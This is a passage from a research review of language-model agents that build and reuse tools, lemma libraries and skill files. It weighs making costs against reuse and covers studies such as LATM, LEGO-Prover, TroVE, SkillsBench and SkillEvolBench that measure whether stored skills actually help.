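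Failed attempts raise M. If three attempts in five succeed and a failure costs as much as a success, the tool in the first example costs 100 and needs 34 uses. In practice, failures can cost much more than successes. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a model writes control programs for robots, and the median successful attempt cost $6.69. Seven attempts succeeded and twelve failed, and each finished program cost $55 with the failures included. A developer who counts only the successful attempts would underestimate the making cost about eightfold.

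### Few makers and many users

Copying a tool takes almost no resources, so the uses that justify making it can come from different users. Suppose 20 users have five problems each, with the same costs as before.

| Arrangement | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Every user solves its problems directly | 20 × 5 × 4 = 400 |
| Every user makes its own tool | 20 × (60 + 5) = 1,300 |
| One maker supplies all 20 users | 60 + (100 × 1) = 160 |

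The users as a group have enough problems to justify making a tool, even though no single user does. With more users, a maker can put more effort into each tool, which favours a few capable makers over many mediocre ones.

This works only if one tool suits all the users. The first version of Weber and Taneja's system recognised a request by its exact phrasing, and it could not handle any of 40 questions that made the same requests in other words. When a small model recognised the requests instead, the system accepted 39 of the 40. That made each use more expensive, so it took more uses to break even.

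LATM's user can also miss a mistake that it might have noticed while working the problem out itself, because it writes one call and the result becomes the answer. If it leaves out the condition about the green book, find_order returns white, green, brown, orange, gray without any warning, and the answer changes from orange to brown. Weber and Taneja saw a similar failure in one of the 39 accepted questions, which was about how many support tickets in the product category had been resolved. The system filled in "product-category" instead of "product", and the query ran normally but returned 0 instead of 19.

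Faults in the tool itself can be just as hard to see. A function that fails on one problem in five still has about a 51% chance of passing three tests (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and every user gets the same kind of problem wrong. A harmful tool would spread in the same way. If each wrong answer takes 10 units of work to fix, a tool with that fault takes an average of 3 units per use rather than 1. In the first example, this moves the break-even point from 20 uses to 60, assuming that direct work makes no mistakes. Adding a check that takes 1 unit to the original example moves the break-even point from 20 uses to 30. If the only way to check an answer is to solve the problem again, the check takes 4 units and the tool never saves work. A user that has no easier way to check therefore has to trust the maker or give up the saving.

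Turning the check into a tool as well can make checking cheaper. *AgentProofBench* (2026) tests programs that verify whether a web agent has completed its task, in place of a model that judges every result afresh. The programs recovered the cost of making them after a median of 12 uses with the cheaper of two models and 10 with the more expensive one, although individual programs needed from 2 to 36. A reusable checker can also be wrong, and it works best when correct results look much alike.

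### Strong makers and weak users on newer models

Later developers have kept LATM's basic arrangement. In *AgentDistill* (2025), for example, a teacher agent builds a set of tools and passes all of them to a student agent, with no training. It is less clear how much more capable the maker has to be than the user, now that cheap models can do much of what only GPT-4 could do in 2023.

In *The Tool Illusion*, Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this on web agents by varying which model made the tools and which model used them. The table shows the agents' success rates on a simulated discussion site when using tools from WALT, a system that turns a website's functions into callable tools.

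| Maker of the tools | GPT-5 as user | GPT-5-mini as user | GPT-5-nano as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 47.4% | 38.6% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | 37.7% | 31.6% | 24.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39.5% | 33.3% | 27.2% |
| GPT-5 | 48.2% | 43.0% | 29.8% |

GPT-5-nano, the weakest user, gained from every maker's tools, and gained more when the maker was stronger. GPT-5-mini did worse with its own tools but better with GPT-5's. GPT-5 lost almost ten points with GPT-4o's tools and gained less than one point, or about one task on this site, with its own. Lou and colleagues conclude that model-made tools help consistently only when the user is clearly weaker than the maker. The pattern was less clear on a second site with a different tool-making system, where GPT-5-mini gained a few points from all three makers, including itself. Tools also usually increased token use, partly because their descriptions take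 up space in the prompt, so an agent may cost more to run with tools even when it solves more tasks.

A tool's form affects which models benefit from it. When Lou and colleagues converted GPT-4o's code tools from another system into written instructions, GPT-5 did better with the instructions than with the code or with neither. It could read the procedure and ignore the parts that did not fit. GPT-5-nano did not benefit in the same way and could do better with code it only had to call.

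Written skills can harm a weaker model's performance. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Transfer*, gave weaker models publicly available skills that improved the results of a strong model, either gpt-5.4 or Qwen3.5-122B. In six of eight set-ups, the weaker model did worse with the skill than without it. On spreadsheet tasks, for instance, the skill raised gpt-5.4's score from 59.0% to 67.5% but lowered gpt-5.4-mini's from 48.0% to 39.5%. Lan and colleagues think this happens because the strong model fills in steps that the text leaves out, such as reopening a file to check the result.

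Their remedy is to run both models on the same tasks, compare the steps they take and write the missing ones into the skill. This brought gpt-5.4-mini up to 51.5%. The version written for gpt-5.4-mini also raised gpt-5.4 to 81.3%, so the extra steps helped the strong model too. Adapting a skill adds to its making cost in the break-even formula, and a maker with several kinds of user may need to adapt it several times. That weakens the case for one maker and many users, unless a single rewritten version suits them all.

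Other libraries have moved to weaker models without any changes. In *SKILL-DISCO* (2026), six models used a skill library built from GPT-4o's runs. All six improved on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based environment. Qwen3.5-9B's success rate rose from about 54% to 98.5% (a relative increase of 80.8%), slightly above GPT-4o's 96.3%. ALFWorld tasks are highly repetitive, which probably makes it easier to write down every step that matters.

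But the strongest model is not always the best maker. *SkillGen* (2026) compares 120 pairings in which one model used a skill made by another. The receiving model did at least as well as it had without the skill in 70% of them, and gained more than five points in 42%. On ALFWorld, the best maker on average was Qwen-2.5-7B, a small and old model. In *WikiSkill* (2026), skills from Qwen-3.5-4B raised Gemini-3.5-Flash from 33.0% to 67.5% on a set of mathematics problems, and skills from the larger Qwen-3.6-27B raised it to 73.9%. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that weaker models' runs were a better source of transferable skills than stronger models', and that a mixture of models was better still, with 73.1% accuracy compared with 36.0% to 59.4% for any single source.

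These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that knowledge passes only from strong models to weak ones. LATM's maker may have needed more ability because it had to invent a general function from three examples, while these newer systems draw skills from records of many attempts. A weak model's failed attempts may show which steps are necessary, whereas a strong model often gets those steps right without writing them down. The maker then needs less ability, but running all those attempts costs money.

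The gap between stronger and weaker models remains when they have to build things from scratch. *LMBuild* (2026) tests how well agents design physical structures from parts. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 61.7 when it could pick existing parts and 34.1 when it had to create every part itself, while frontier models did as well or better when they made their own parts. *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (2026) finds a similar divide among agents that look for the causes of software failures. The best set of ready-made tools raised three weaker Qwen models' scores for locating the fault by 14.4 to 44.8 points, but Qwen3.7-Plus, the strongest, did better without them.

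Strong models can still gain from tools made by others. In the web experiments, Lou and colleagues also tested a large collection of interfaces written by human developers, which let an agent send requests directly to a website instead of clicking through its pages. These interfaces raised GPT-5's score from 36.5% to 49.9% and helped every other model too.

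## LEGO-Prover and TroVE: libraries that were rarely reused

LATM's tools were easy to reuse because every problem in a task had the same form. Reuse is harder in competition mathematics, where two problems may have little in common and a stored item has to be fairly general to help with both. LEGO-Prover and TroVE build libraries for such problems. Each solved more of them than the methods its developers compared it with, and the developers attributed much of the improvement to the library. Other researchers later found that stored items almost never appeared in more than one solution.

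### A library of lemmas

A lemma is a proved statement used as a step in proving something else. A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows. *LEGO-Prover* (2023) presents a system that uses ChatGPT to turn proofs written in English into proofs for Isabelle, a proof assistant. The system's prover works through each problem as follows.

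1. ChatGPT breaks the English proof into steps and proposes lemmas that might help, known as requests.
2. The program searches the library with these requests and the problem statement, and retrieves four to six stored lemmas.
3. ChatGPT writes a complete Isabelle file, which can contain retrieved lemmas, new lemmas and the main proof.
4. Isabelle checks the file. The program adds the lemmas that pass to the library, and adds the statements of those that fail to the list of requests.

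A second part, the evolver, runs at the same time. It tries to prove the requests and also rewrites stored lemmas into new ones, for instance by replacing specific numbers with variables. Isabelle checks these too.

The library grew to 22,532 lemmas, about half of which the evolver had made by rewriting others. The LEGO-Prover paper shows these as trees, with each rewritten lemma below its parent. A rewritten lemma is a revised copy that does not call its parent, so the trees show lineages, even though they look like layers. The prover also copies a stored lemma's text into the new file rather than calling it, so deleting the original would not break the proof.

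On miniF2F, a set of 488 problems at the level of high-school competitions, LEGO-Prover solved 55.3% of the validation problems and 50.0% of the test problems when given English proofs written by people. The best earlier method solved 48.0% and 45.5%. In a smaller test on the validation problems, LEGO-Prover solved 50.4% with the library and 47.1% without it, a difference of about eight problems. However, the version without the library also lacked the evolver, so it did not get the extra attempts at failed lemmas.

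The developers also read 135 successful proofs and found that retrieved lemmas had helped with 24% of them. About half of that 24%, or roughly 16 proofs, contained a retrieved lemma directly, and the rest contained a new lemma modelled on a retrieved one. This is good evidence that retrieved lemmas were used, but it doesn't show that any lemma was used more than once, because the 16 proofs could easily have contained 16 different lemmas.

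### A toolbox of Python functions

In *TroVE*, Wang, Neubig and Fried (2024) had CodeLlama-7B, a small open model, answer questions by writing Python programs. For each question, the model writes 15 programs. Five may import functions from a toolbox saved from earlier questions, five create a new function, and five use only ordinary Python. The system runs all 15 and takes the most common answer. If several answers tie, it prefers the program with the fewest operations. If the chosen program includes a new function, the system adds that function to the toolbox. TroVE has no access to the correct answers, so agreement among the programs is its only check.

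After every 200 questions, the system deletes functions with fewer than ½ log₁₀(n) uses, where n is the number of questions so far. At n = 200 the threshold is about 1.15, so a function needs two uses to be kept. The threshold rises so slowly that two uses are still enough at n = 10,000.

TroVE was tested on 3,201 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems in seven subjects. Its reported accuracy was 20%, compared with 12% for the same model writing ordinary programs. Its toolboxes held at most ten items per subject, which the developers saw as a sign of efficiency. But a toolbox would also stay small if the model found few functions worth reusing.

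### Counting how often stored items came back

In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) counted the first solution containing a stored lemma as a use and each further one as a reuse. They counted twice, searching first for the lemma's full text and then for its name alone.

Searching by name catches lemmas that the model copied with small changes, but it can also count a different lemma as reused because it has the same name. In one proof, the prover had retrieved a lemma called algebra_1_generalized, which expands (a + b)² for natural numbers. The finished proof has a lemma with that name, but this one expands (a − b)(a + c) for real numbers.

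LEGO-Prover's developers had published the logs of their successful attempts. The table shows how many lemmas came back in a second solution.

| Problems and source of the English proofs | Problems solved | Lemmas shown to the prover | Reused word for word | Reused by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation, GPT-4 | 127 | 374 | 0 | 1 |
| Validation, people | 135 | 265 | 0 | 1 |
| Test, GPT-4 | 111 | 255 | 0 | 2 |
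| Test, people | 122 | 339 | 1 | 2 |

Only 1,233 of the more than 20,000 lemmas reached the prover in these attempts, and one of those appeared word for word in two solutions. No lemma appeared in three solutions, even when matched by name alone. These counts exclude the evolver's use of stored lemmas.

TroVE's logs were not public, so the team ran the system again. The new run ended with 15 functions, in only three of the seven subjects. Across 3,201 questions, correct solutions reused only is_perfect_square, once, and is_prime, twice. Both functions are so simple that a model could write them again in a few lines. The team did not count stored import statements such as "import math", because a model would probably write those anyway.

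### Self-correction, voting and extra attempts

If the libraries were hardly reused, something else must have raised accuracy. For LEGO-Prover, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suggest self-correction, in which a model retries something that failed. When Isabelle rejects a lemma, LEGO-Prover turns the lemma's statement into a request. The evolver may then prove the lemma, and the prover can retrieve the result on its next attempt at the same problem. The library is useful here because it stores work between attempts at one problem, even if no other problem ever needs the lemma.

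To test this, the team gave each problem its own library, which kept the repeated attempts but stopped lemmas from passing between problems. They ran both versions twice on 12 problems with GPT-4o-mini, and the version without sharing solved only one fewer problem each time. The lemmas that might have made the difference were basic facts, such as a² ≥ 0. This test is much better designed than one that removes the whole library, but 12 problems are very few. The team acknowledges that a small set also gives the full system less chance to find shared lemmas.

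The researchers suggest that TroVE's performance comes from self-consistency, which means taking the most common of many answers. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and its wrong answers are all different. About six of 15 programs will then agree on the correct answer, so the vote will nearly always be right. The researchers turned off imports from the toolbox and kept the total at 15 programs. Accuracy rose in three of the four subjects, for example from 25.8% to 29.0% in number theory, and fell slightly in geometry.

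Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025), in *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, then gave the ordinary method 15 programs per question as well.

| Method | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Ordinary programs, as first reported | 12% |
| Ordinary programs, one per question | 14% |
| Ordinary programs, 15 per question | 24% |
| TroVE, as first reported | 20% |
| TroVE, run again | 22% |
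| TroVE, run again with its voting corrected | 25% |

The first two figures are similar, which suggests that the original comparison was between one program and 15. The last row corrects a mismatch between TroVE's description and its code, which chose a winner from each group of five programs and then voted among the three winners. Even with this correction, TroVE's one-point lead was not statistically significant.

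Sesterhenn and colleagues credit the extra computation rather than self-consistency. But the two explanations are mostly compatible, because voting requires generating several answers, which takes extra computation, and the ordinary method also used voting. TroVE took 148 hours to make the same number of model calls that the ordinary method made in 84.

Writing a function may help a model even if it never uses the function again. Of TroVE's three kinds of program, the kind that creates a function was the only one that could solve 8% of the questions in the dataset, and the kind that imports a function was the only one that could solve another 4%. Having to state a general method first may make the model reason more carefully.

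### How accuracy can rise without reuse

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of a library, as an invented example shows. An agent faces 100 unrelated problems and has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. Without a library, it tries each problem once and solves about 30. With a library, it responds to a failure by writing a helper function, storing it and trying again. If the second attempt also has a 30% chance of success, the agent solves about 51 problems (1 − 0.7² = 51%).

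The library now holds about 70 functions, and no problem has used a function written for another. Accuracy still rose by 21 points because the agent had a second attempt at each problem. With two attempts and no library, it would also solve 51 problems. Removing the library and the second attempt together would lower accuracy by 21 points, which could be mistaken for strong evidence that the agent depends on its library. A fair removal test therefore has to keep both attempts and remove only the sharing of functions between problems.

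### Use, partial use and equal cost

Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) repeated the counts with newer models in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, a longer study of LEGO-Prover. They ran GPT-4o-mini on the full miniF2F test set, and the more expensive GPT-4o and o3-mini on random parts of it. Each row of the table is the total of three runs.

| Model and share of the test set | Successful proofs | Proofs with a retrieved lemma word for word | Proofs with a retrieved lemma's name | Lemmas reused word for word | Lemmas reused by name |
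|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, 100% | 189 | 13 | 47 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4o, 20% | 43 | 2 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, 10% | 21 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| o3-mini, 10% | 20 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The models sometimes used a stored lemma, but each lemma was useful for only one problem. They reused a lemma by name only once, in a faulty step that the system's repair rules later replaced.

LEGO-Prover's developers had argued that many lemmas help as examples to imitate, which an exact search would miss. The 2025 study therefore measures partial use. Let N be the number of words and symbols in a lemma, and d the smallest number of them that somebody would have to delete or replace for the lemma to appear in the solution. Adding words costs nothing, since a proof normally contains more than one lemma. The similarity is then:

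similarity = 1 − d / N

If a lemma has 20 words and five need changing to match a solution, its similarity to that solution is 0.75. The team compared the retrieved lemmas with lemmas that LEGO-Prover had written but not shown to the prover. At high similarity, the retrieved lemmas matched a solution more often, so the prover was using them. When the team counted only lemmas that matched at least two solutions, the difference disappeared. The measure could miss a proof that borrows a lemma's general idea in different words.

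The search also limits how much reuse is possible. Suppose it returns lemmas A and B for one problem, B and C for another, and D and E for a third. Only B can appear in two solutions, so at most two of the three problems can share a lemma, however good the lemmas are. Some of LEGO-Prover's problems had no retrieved lemma in common with any other solved problem, so the search may explain part of the low reuse count.

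Finally, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues compared LEGO-Prover's cost with that of Draft-Sketch-Prove, which has no library and prompts a model to translate the English proof directly into Isabelle. One LEGO-Prover attempt cost about six times as much with GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4o, and 14 times as much with o3-mini, largely because the evolver also calls the model.

| Model and share of the test set | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same cost |
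|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, 100% | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o, 20% | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o, 10% | 25.0% | 29.2% | 22.2% |
| o3-mini, 10% | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

With GPT-4o and o3-mini, LEGO-Prover does better than Draft-Sketch-Prove when both get the same number of attempts, but the advantage vanishes at equal cost. A library might need time to become useful, so the team also gave Draft-Sketch-Prove more attempts, up to LEGO-Prover's full budget. Draft-Sketch-Prove stayed well ahead with GPT-4o-mini, and the two were about equal with GPT-4o. The team could not afford the same test with o3-mini. By the break-even formula, LEGO-Prover made thousands of lemmas but used hardly any of them often enough to recover the cost of making them.

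### How far the negative results reach

These studies cover two systems, mostly on mathematics, with models that are now old. The GPT-4o and o3-mini runs used small samples (10% of the test set is about 24 problems). LEGO-Prover with GPT-4o-mini scored far below the 50.0% its developers had reported with ChatGPT. The team checked whether the wording of the prompts caused the gap and found no sign that it did, so the gap remains unexplained.

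The most important objection is that the problems may offer little to reuse. After reading through MATH, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues tentatively concluded that its questions are too diverse, and that standard Python libraries already cover what they share. A system could therefore be able to build a reusable library but never get the chance. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) measures the opportunity for reuse by labelling the core skills that each task needs. Across its five domains, an average of 69.5% of tasks needed at least one core skill that an earlier task had needed. On tasks like these, a reuse count near zero would be much stronger evidence against a system.

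Low reuse also occurs outside mathematics. According to the 2025 study, the agent DynaSaur rarely reused its stored functions but still did very well on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks. In preliminary results from Sesterhenn and colleagues on three sets of questions about tables, TroVE again gained little over the ordinary method when both had the same number of attempts.

A function can also be worth writing to help human readers. In the TroVE paper, six people checked solutions to 100 table questions. They judged 87% of TroVE's solutions correctly, at 17.5 seconds each, compared with 77% and 25.5 seconds for ordinary programs. Functions written for a single question improved the checkers' accuracy just as much, though not their speed.

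### Where later systems report more reuse

Agents that work on websites reuse skills much more often. In *WebXSkill* (2026), an agent running on GPT-5 called at least one stored skill in 70.8% of tasks, but in only 16.5% of its steps. A 12-step task with two skill calls counts as a full task in the first figure, while only two of its 12 steps count in the second. *SkillFlow* (2026) counts a task even if the agent only reads a stored skill, which makes high rates easier to reach. Rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

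*SkillAny* (2026) reports the share of steps by site: 56% on a shopping site, 53% on a map site and 31% on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. Shoppers search, filter and open products in much the same way each time, whereas work on GitLab probably depends more on the particular project. Agents also reuse skills on unfamiliar kinds of website, but at a lower rate. In *Beyond Domains* (2026), the reuse rate on such sites was 35.4% for SkillMigrator, which matches skills by patterns of interaction, and 31% for an earlier system, PolySkill. The two had almost the same success rate, but SkillMigrator needed fewer model calls.

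The most detailed counts come from *SEAR* (2026), a robotics study in which several models wrote control programs and built up libraries over a series of tasks. Opus reused the most skills, with 202 different ones in 660 imports, while the other models reused between 26 and 126. The most popular tenth of skills accounted for 40% to 68% of uses, and most skills in the libraries were never used. Separate libraries also converged on the same ideas under different names, which suggests that the tasks or the models' habits determine which skills later ones build on.

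Some of these skills carried over to a different simulator, where 12 of them were used in 52% of the programs that Opus wrote. They were mostly routines for moving the arm and gripping objects, which nearly every task requires. Reuse may be rarer in mathematics because Python and Isabelle already come with the functions and lemmas that most problems share, whereas an agent with a new robot or website often has to write the common routines itself.

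High reuse does not prove that a library helps. *LAGO* (2026) describes a system that assigns parts of a task to stored helpers, and 78.8% to 86.4% of the helpers it used came from the library. The paper cautions that this measures retrieval, not the value of the retrieved helpers. In one run of 150 tasks, the library also started with 123 helpers, so the agent had plenty to reuse.

*Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* (2026) compares results with and without a skill in 160 cases. Loading the skill turned a wrong result into a correct one in 18 cases and a correct result into a wrong one in three. In 124 cases it used extra tokens without changing whether the result was correct. An agent that loaded a skill every time would therefore have a perfect usage rate, even though most of those loads would not improve its results.

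*Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026) tested reuse more directly by giving agents a skill from one simulated robot task and measuring their performance on another. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 30% to 44%, and its average time fell from 86 to 66 minutes. Opus 5's success rate fell from 60% to 56%, but its average time dropped from 77 to 44 minutes. *When the World Is the Test Suite* also finds that, across physical-world agents, reuse reduces the resources needed to adapt to a new task more reliably than it raises success.

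## SkillsBench: self-written skills compared with curated ones

LEGO-Prover and TroVE rarely reused what they stored, but a reuse count does not measure the quality of the stored items. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested quality by having agents attempt the same tasks with no skills, with curated skills and with self-written ones. A curated skill is one that somebody has selected, written or checked before the agent receives it. In the latest edition, curated skills raised the pass rate of every agent, while self-written skills lowered it for all three agents that tried them.

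### One task, three conditions

Each task consists of an instruction written by a person, a reference solution, a test script that checks the result, and a sealed software environment with the data. No model judges the result, and a run passes only if it passes every test. Most tasks would take a human specialist one to four hours.

A curated skill could give away the answer to a task. To prevent this, Li and colleagues accept only skills that apply to a class of problems, and reject any that contain a task's file names, constants or expected outputs. The task instructions never mention the skills, so the agent has to find them itself.

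On one task, flood-risk-analysis, a curated skill raised the pass rate from 1.9% of runs (one in 54) to 68.5%. The agent gets streamflow records from the US Geological Survey and has to identify the stations at risk of flooding, which requires estimating the average number of years between floods of a given size. Without the skill, agents used a simple threshold or fitted the wrong statistical distribution. The skill specifies Log-Pearson Type III, the distribution that the Survey uses, and gives the exact Python calls and the meaning of their parameters. The agents could already write Python and read the data, but they didn't know or didn't apply this professional convention.

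SkillsBench tests self-written skills in two separate sessions. In the first, an agent inspects the task and its environment, with only a skill-writing guide from the AI company Anthropic as help. The agent is instructed in its prompt to write skills for a fresh solver and not to solve the task directly. In the second, a new agent running on the same model gets the task and the finished skills, but none of the first agent's reasoning.

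### The results in each edition

Jiang and colleagues report that the first edition of SkillsBench had 86 tasks and seven configurations. A configuration is a model paired with a harness, the program that runs the model as an agent. Over 7,308 runs, curated skills raised the average pass rate from 24.3% to 40.6%. With self-written skills, the average pass rate was 1.3 percentage points lower than with no skills, which is close to no effect.

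The latest edition has 87 tasks and 18 configurations. Curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, with gains ranging from 4.1 to 25.7 points. Li and colleagues tested self-written skills on only three of the configurations.

| Configuration | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% (−8.1) | 61.2% (+18.2) |
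| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% (−11.3) | 66.5% (+19.7) |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% (−11.5) | 60.8% (+24.8) |

The models and the set of tasks have changed since the first edition, so comparing editions doesn't show that agents have become worse at writing skills. But the drop in pass rates with self-written skills in the latest edition is too large to dismiss. Some runs with self-written skills are missing (three of 261 for two of the configurations, eight for Gemini), but even if all of them had passed, the pass rates would still be about 7, 10 and 8 points below those without skills. Claude Code also ran at a higher reasoning setting with self-written skills than without any, which should have helped it.

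SkillsBench probably overestimates the gain from curated skills. Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and they used only skills from the best quarter of the ones they rated. They also did not test whether extra text of the same length would have helped. Even so, curated skills lowered the average pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, often because they prescribed a heavy procedure where a simpler one would have worked.

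### What went wrong with the self-written skills

Li and colleagues read a few runs in detail, choosing ones where the three conditions gave very different results. In 10 of 12 audited runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the solver never listed, read or mentioned the skills.

In Claude Code, writing the skill could use up the time for the task itself, because the skill-writing and solving sessions ran within one trial. On a task to convert a 3D model to another file format, the skill-writing agent converted the model correctly while preparing its skill. It saved the file only in a temporary folder, because its prompt told it not to solve the task. The trial ended before the solver had produced anything.

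Solvers that did use a self-written skill tended to trust it. In 3d-scan-calc, the agent has to work out the mass of a scanned object. The self-written skill listed as a "critical gotcha" that the coordinates were in millimetres and that a script had to convert them. Two solver runs used the script without checking this and got a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand, although every other step was right. The curated skill for the same task includes a warning not to assume millimetres. Ten days after these runs, however, the benchmark's maintainers changed the checker so that it also accepts the millimetre reading, so the agent's guess may have been reasonable.

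The clearest success came from a skill that works on only one web page. The task was to fix a page whose layout shifts, and the first agent's skill listed the exact components at fault and the identifiers that the checker looks for. The solver passed with this skill, while agents with the general advice in the curated skill failed.

These cases do not fully explain the table. A solver that ignores its skills should do about as well as an agent without any, yet Codex and Gemini CLI did more than 11 points worse. Solvers may have read harmful skills more often in the unaudited runs, or something else may have differed between the conditions. Li and colleagues treat the self-written results as a diagnostic and keep them out of their main comparison. It seems safe to conclude that this way of writing skills did not help, but the size of the harm is uncertain.

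### When the writer can already see the task

In SkillsBench, an agent writes a skill for a task it can see, and a solver then uses the skill on that same task. This is a poor imitation of a skill library because the agent never learns from a completed attempt, no skill has to work on a second task, and no other agent's experience can improve a skill. The agent also has good reason to write an answer key, since that would help the solver most.

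A model writing its own skill also has no more information than it has when solving the task, because it can read the same instruction and files in both cases. Writing down a procedure might still help the model organise its thoughts, but it cannot supply a fact the model does not know, such as which distribution hydrologists use.

*FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) compared the same three conditions on investment tasks, such as building a portfolio or estimating its losses in a crisis. The table leaves out the model Phi-4, which scored zero in every condition.

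| Condition | Mean score | Median tokens per episode |
|---|---|---|
| No skills | 0.366 | 19,952 |
| Self-written skills | 0.371 | 40,034 |
| Curated skills | 0.528 | 22,546 |

Self-written skills doubled token use but produced no statistically significant gain. Agents loaded them in 97.7% of episodes, so this time the solvers were not ignoring them. Risk management showed a small gain of 0.034, and the other two areas showed none.

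Besides their text, the curated skills provided tested scripts and finance tools that agents without skills did not have. Some tasks require the agent to pass a table of 900 numbers to an optimiser. If the model copies out the table itself, the last few digits change, which changes the best portfolio. A curated script receives the exact numbers directly, which written advice alone cannot make happen.

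Each self-written skill in FinSkillBench lasts for one episode, which is also the main limitation of SkillsBench. The agent also has to write the skill, reload it and finish the task within 12 turns. Bek and colleagues suggest that self-written skills might still be useful if agents kept, tested and corrected them over many episodes, but did not try this.

### Skills written before the task is known

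Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents*, raise the same objection to SkillsBench and offer an alternative, SkillGenBench. A writer model turns a code repository or a set of long documents into skills, which a separate model, MiniMax-2.5, then uses on 187 tasks. The writer model either sees the task first or has to write a whole library before seeing any tasks.

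In one task, the agent must redraw a photograph of a mountain in the style of an anime director. The software handles colours in the order blue, green, red rather than the usual red, green, blue, so an agent that overlooks this makes warm colours look cool. The repository contains what the skill's writer needs to know, and a good skill would include it. The writer therefore has substantial source material to condense, unlike in SkillsBench.

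Zhou and colleagues tried five methods of generating skills, with six models as writers. Without skills, MiniMax-2.5 solved 13.8% of the repository tasks and 23.4% of the document tasks within three attempts. It averaged 14.4% and 25.0% with skills from the best method, and 12.2% and 21.9% with skills from the simplest method, a single prompt. The margin of error for one method with one writer is about five points, so these differences are too small to mean much.

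Libraries written in advance generally did worse than skills written after seeing the task, and MiniMax-2.5 sometimes scored lower with them than with no skills. Zhou and colleagues report this comparison only for repository tasks and two of the writers, so it needs repeating. But it suggests that showing the writer the task, as SkillsBench did, probably helped self-written skills rather than putting them at a disadvantage, because the writer could tell which details mattered.

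The way SkillGenBench was built also provides some evidence that models can write useful skills. For each candidate task, the team generated a reference skill, revised it using feedback from the task's test cases, and kept the task only if an agent could pass it with that skill. These skills were revised and judged with the same tests, so they may not work elsewhere. But they do show that a model can write a working procedure into a skill file when it gets reliable feedback on its mistakes.

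### Skills that agents correct over several attempts

To find out whether agents improve their skills over time, researchers have to separate the tasks used for learning from those used for scoring. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (2026) gives a definition that does this. The agent starts with a skill s₀, which may be empty. In round t, it runs training tasks with the current skill sₜ and collects feedback Fₜ. An editor E then writes a candidate revision:

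s′ₜ = E(sₜ, Fₜ)

A check on training or validation tasks determines whether the candidate skill replaces the current one. The test tasks are not used to edit or choose the skill, so writing a training task's answers into it would not improve its final test score.

*SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler test with 20 tasks, each in several variants with different data or wording. A writer model is given one variant and writes a skill, which a solver running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then uses on all the variants. The table gives the results for one of the six writer models.

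| Skills given to the solver | Variants solved | Share of skills used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | – |
| Written in a single pass | 30.3% | 58.0% |
| Revised after the agent's own review | 26.5% | 51.3% |
| Revised with a teacher's hints | 34.0% | 49.3% |
| Written with Anthropic's skill-creation procedure | 16.7% | 82.8% |
| Written by people | 74.5% | 87.7% |

In the study by Zhong and colleagues, self-written skills clearly helped, although 17 of the 20 tasks were adapted from SkillsBench. One likely reason is that the study kept only tasks on which an agent failed at least half the time without a skill but could succeed with a human-written one, which left more room for improvement. The gains were largest on tasks with a clear, repeatable procedure, while skills for open-ended tasks could do harm. Across all the skill writers, the best method closed only about 45% of the gap between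 using no skills and using human-written ones.

The agent's own review made its skills slightly worse in this case, and further rounds of self-review did not help. Skills kept improving with a teacher's hints, but the teacher could read the human-written skills, so the hints gave the agent some curated knowledge. The solver also used most of the skills from Anthropic's procedure but gained the least from them, which is another reason not to treat usage as a measure of value.

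*SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives agents longer to learn and then tests them on harder tasks. It has 30 families of six related tasks. The agent learns on the first three, which are a basic version and two variations. After each task, a separate model call reads a summary of the run and the checker's feedback, and can write or revise a skill. The researchers then freeze the library and test the agent on the other three tasks. One hides the need for the skill inside a broader request, another contains tempting shortcuts, and the last requires the agent to combine several skills. Finally, the agent repeats the learning tasks with the frozen library.

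The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 show why the separation matters. In this experiment, the model started with an incomplete curated skill for each family and revised it as it worked.

| Tasks | Without skills | With revised skills |
|---|---|---|
| Learning tasks, repeated at the end | 37.8% | 51.1% |
| New tasks, all three kinds | 38.9% | 38.9% |

There was a gain of 13 points on the learning tasks but none on the new tasks, so measuring only the learning tasks would have been misleading. Lei and colleagues found a similar pattern across ten model configurations, including when agents wrote their skills from scratch. Skills often helped on the tasks that had produced them but did not reliably improve results on new tasks.

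Agents often did better with the raw records of earlier runs than with skills made from those records. When a model condenses the records into a skill, it apparently often leaves out something a later task needs. More frequent updates did not reliably fix this, because they also added details that applied to only one episode.

Peng and colleagues likewise found mixed effects across the 100 tasks of EvoClawBench. Without skills, scores differed greatly between harnesses. Agents scored below 20% with every model in OpenClaw, and between 56% and 96% in nanobot. A skill's measured value in one harness may therefore be a poor guide to its value in another.

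### Consequences for a library that only agents write

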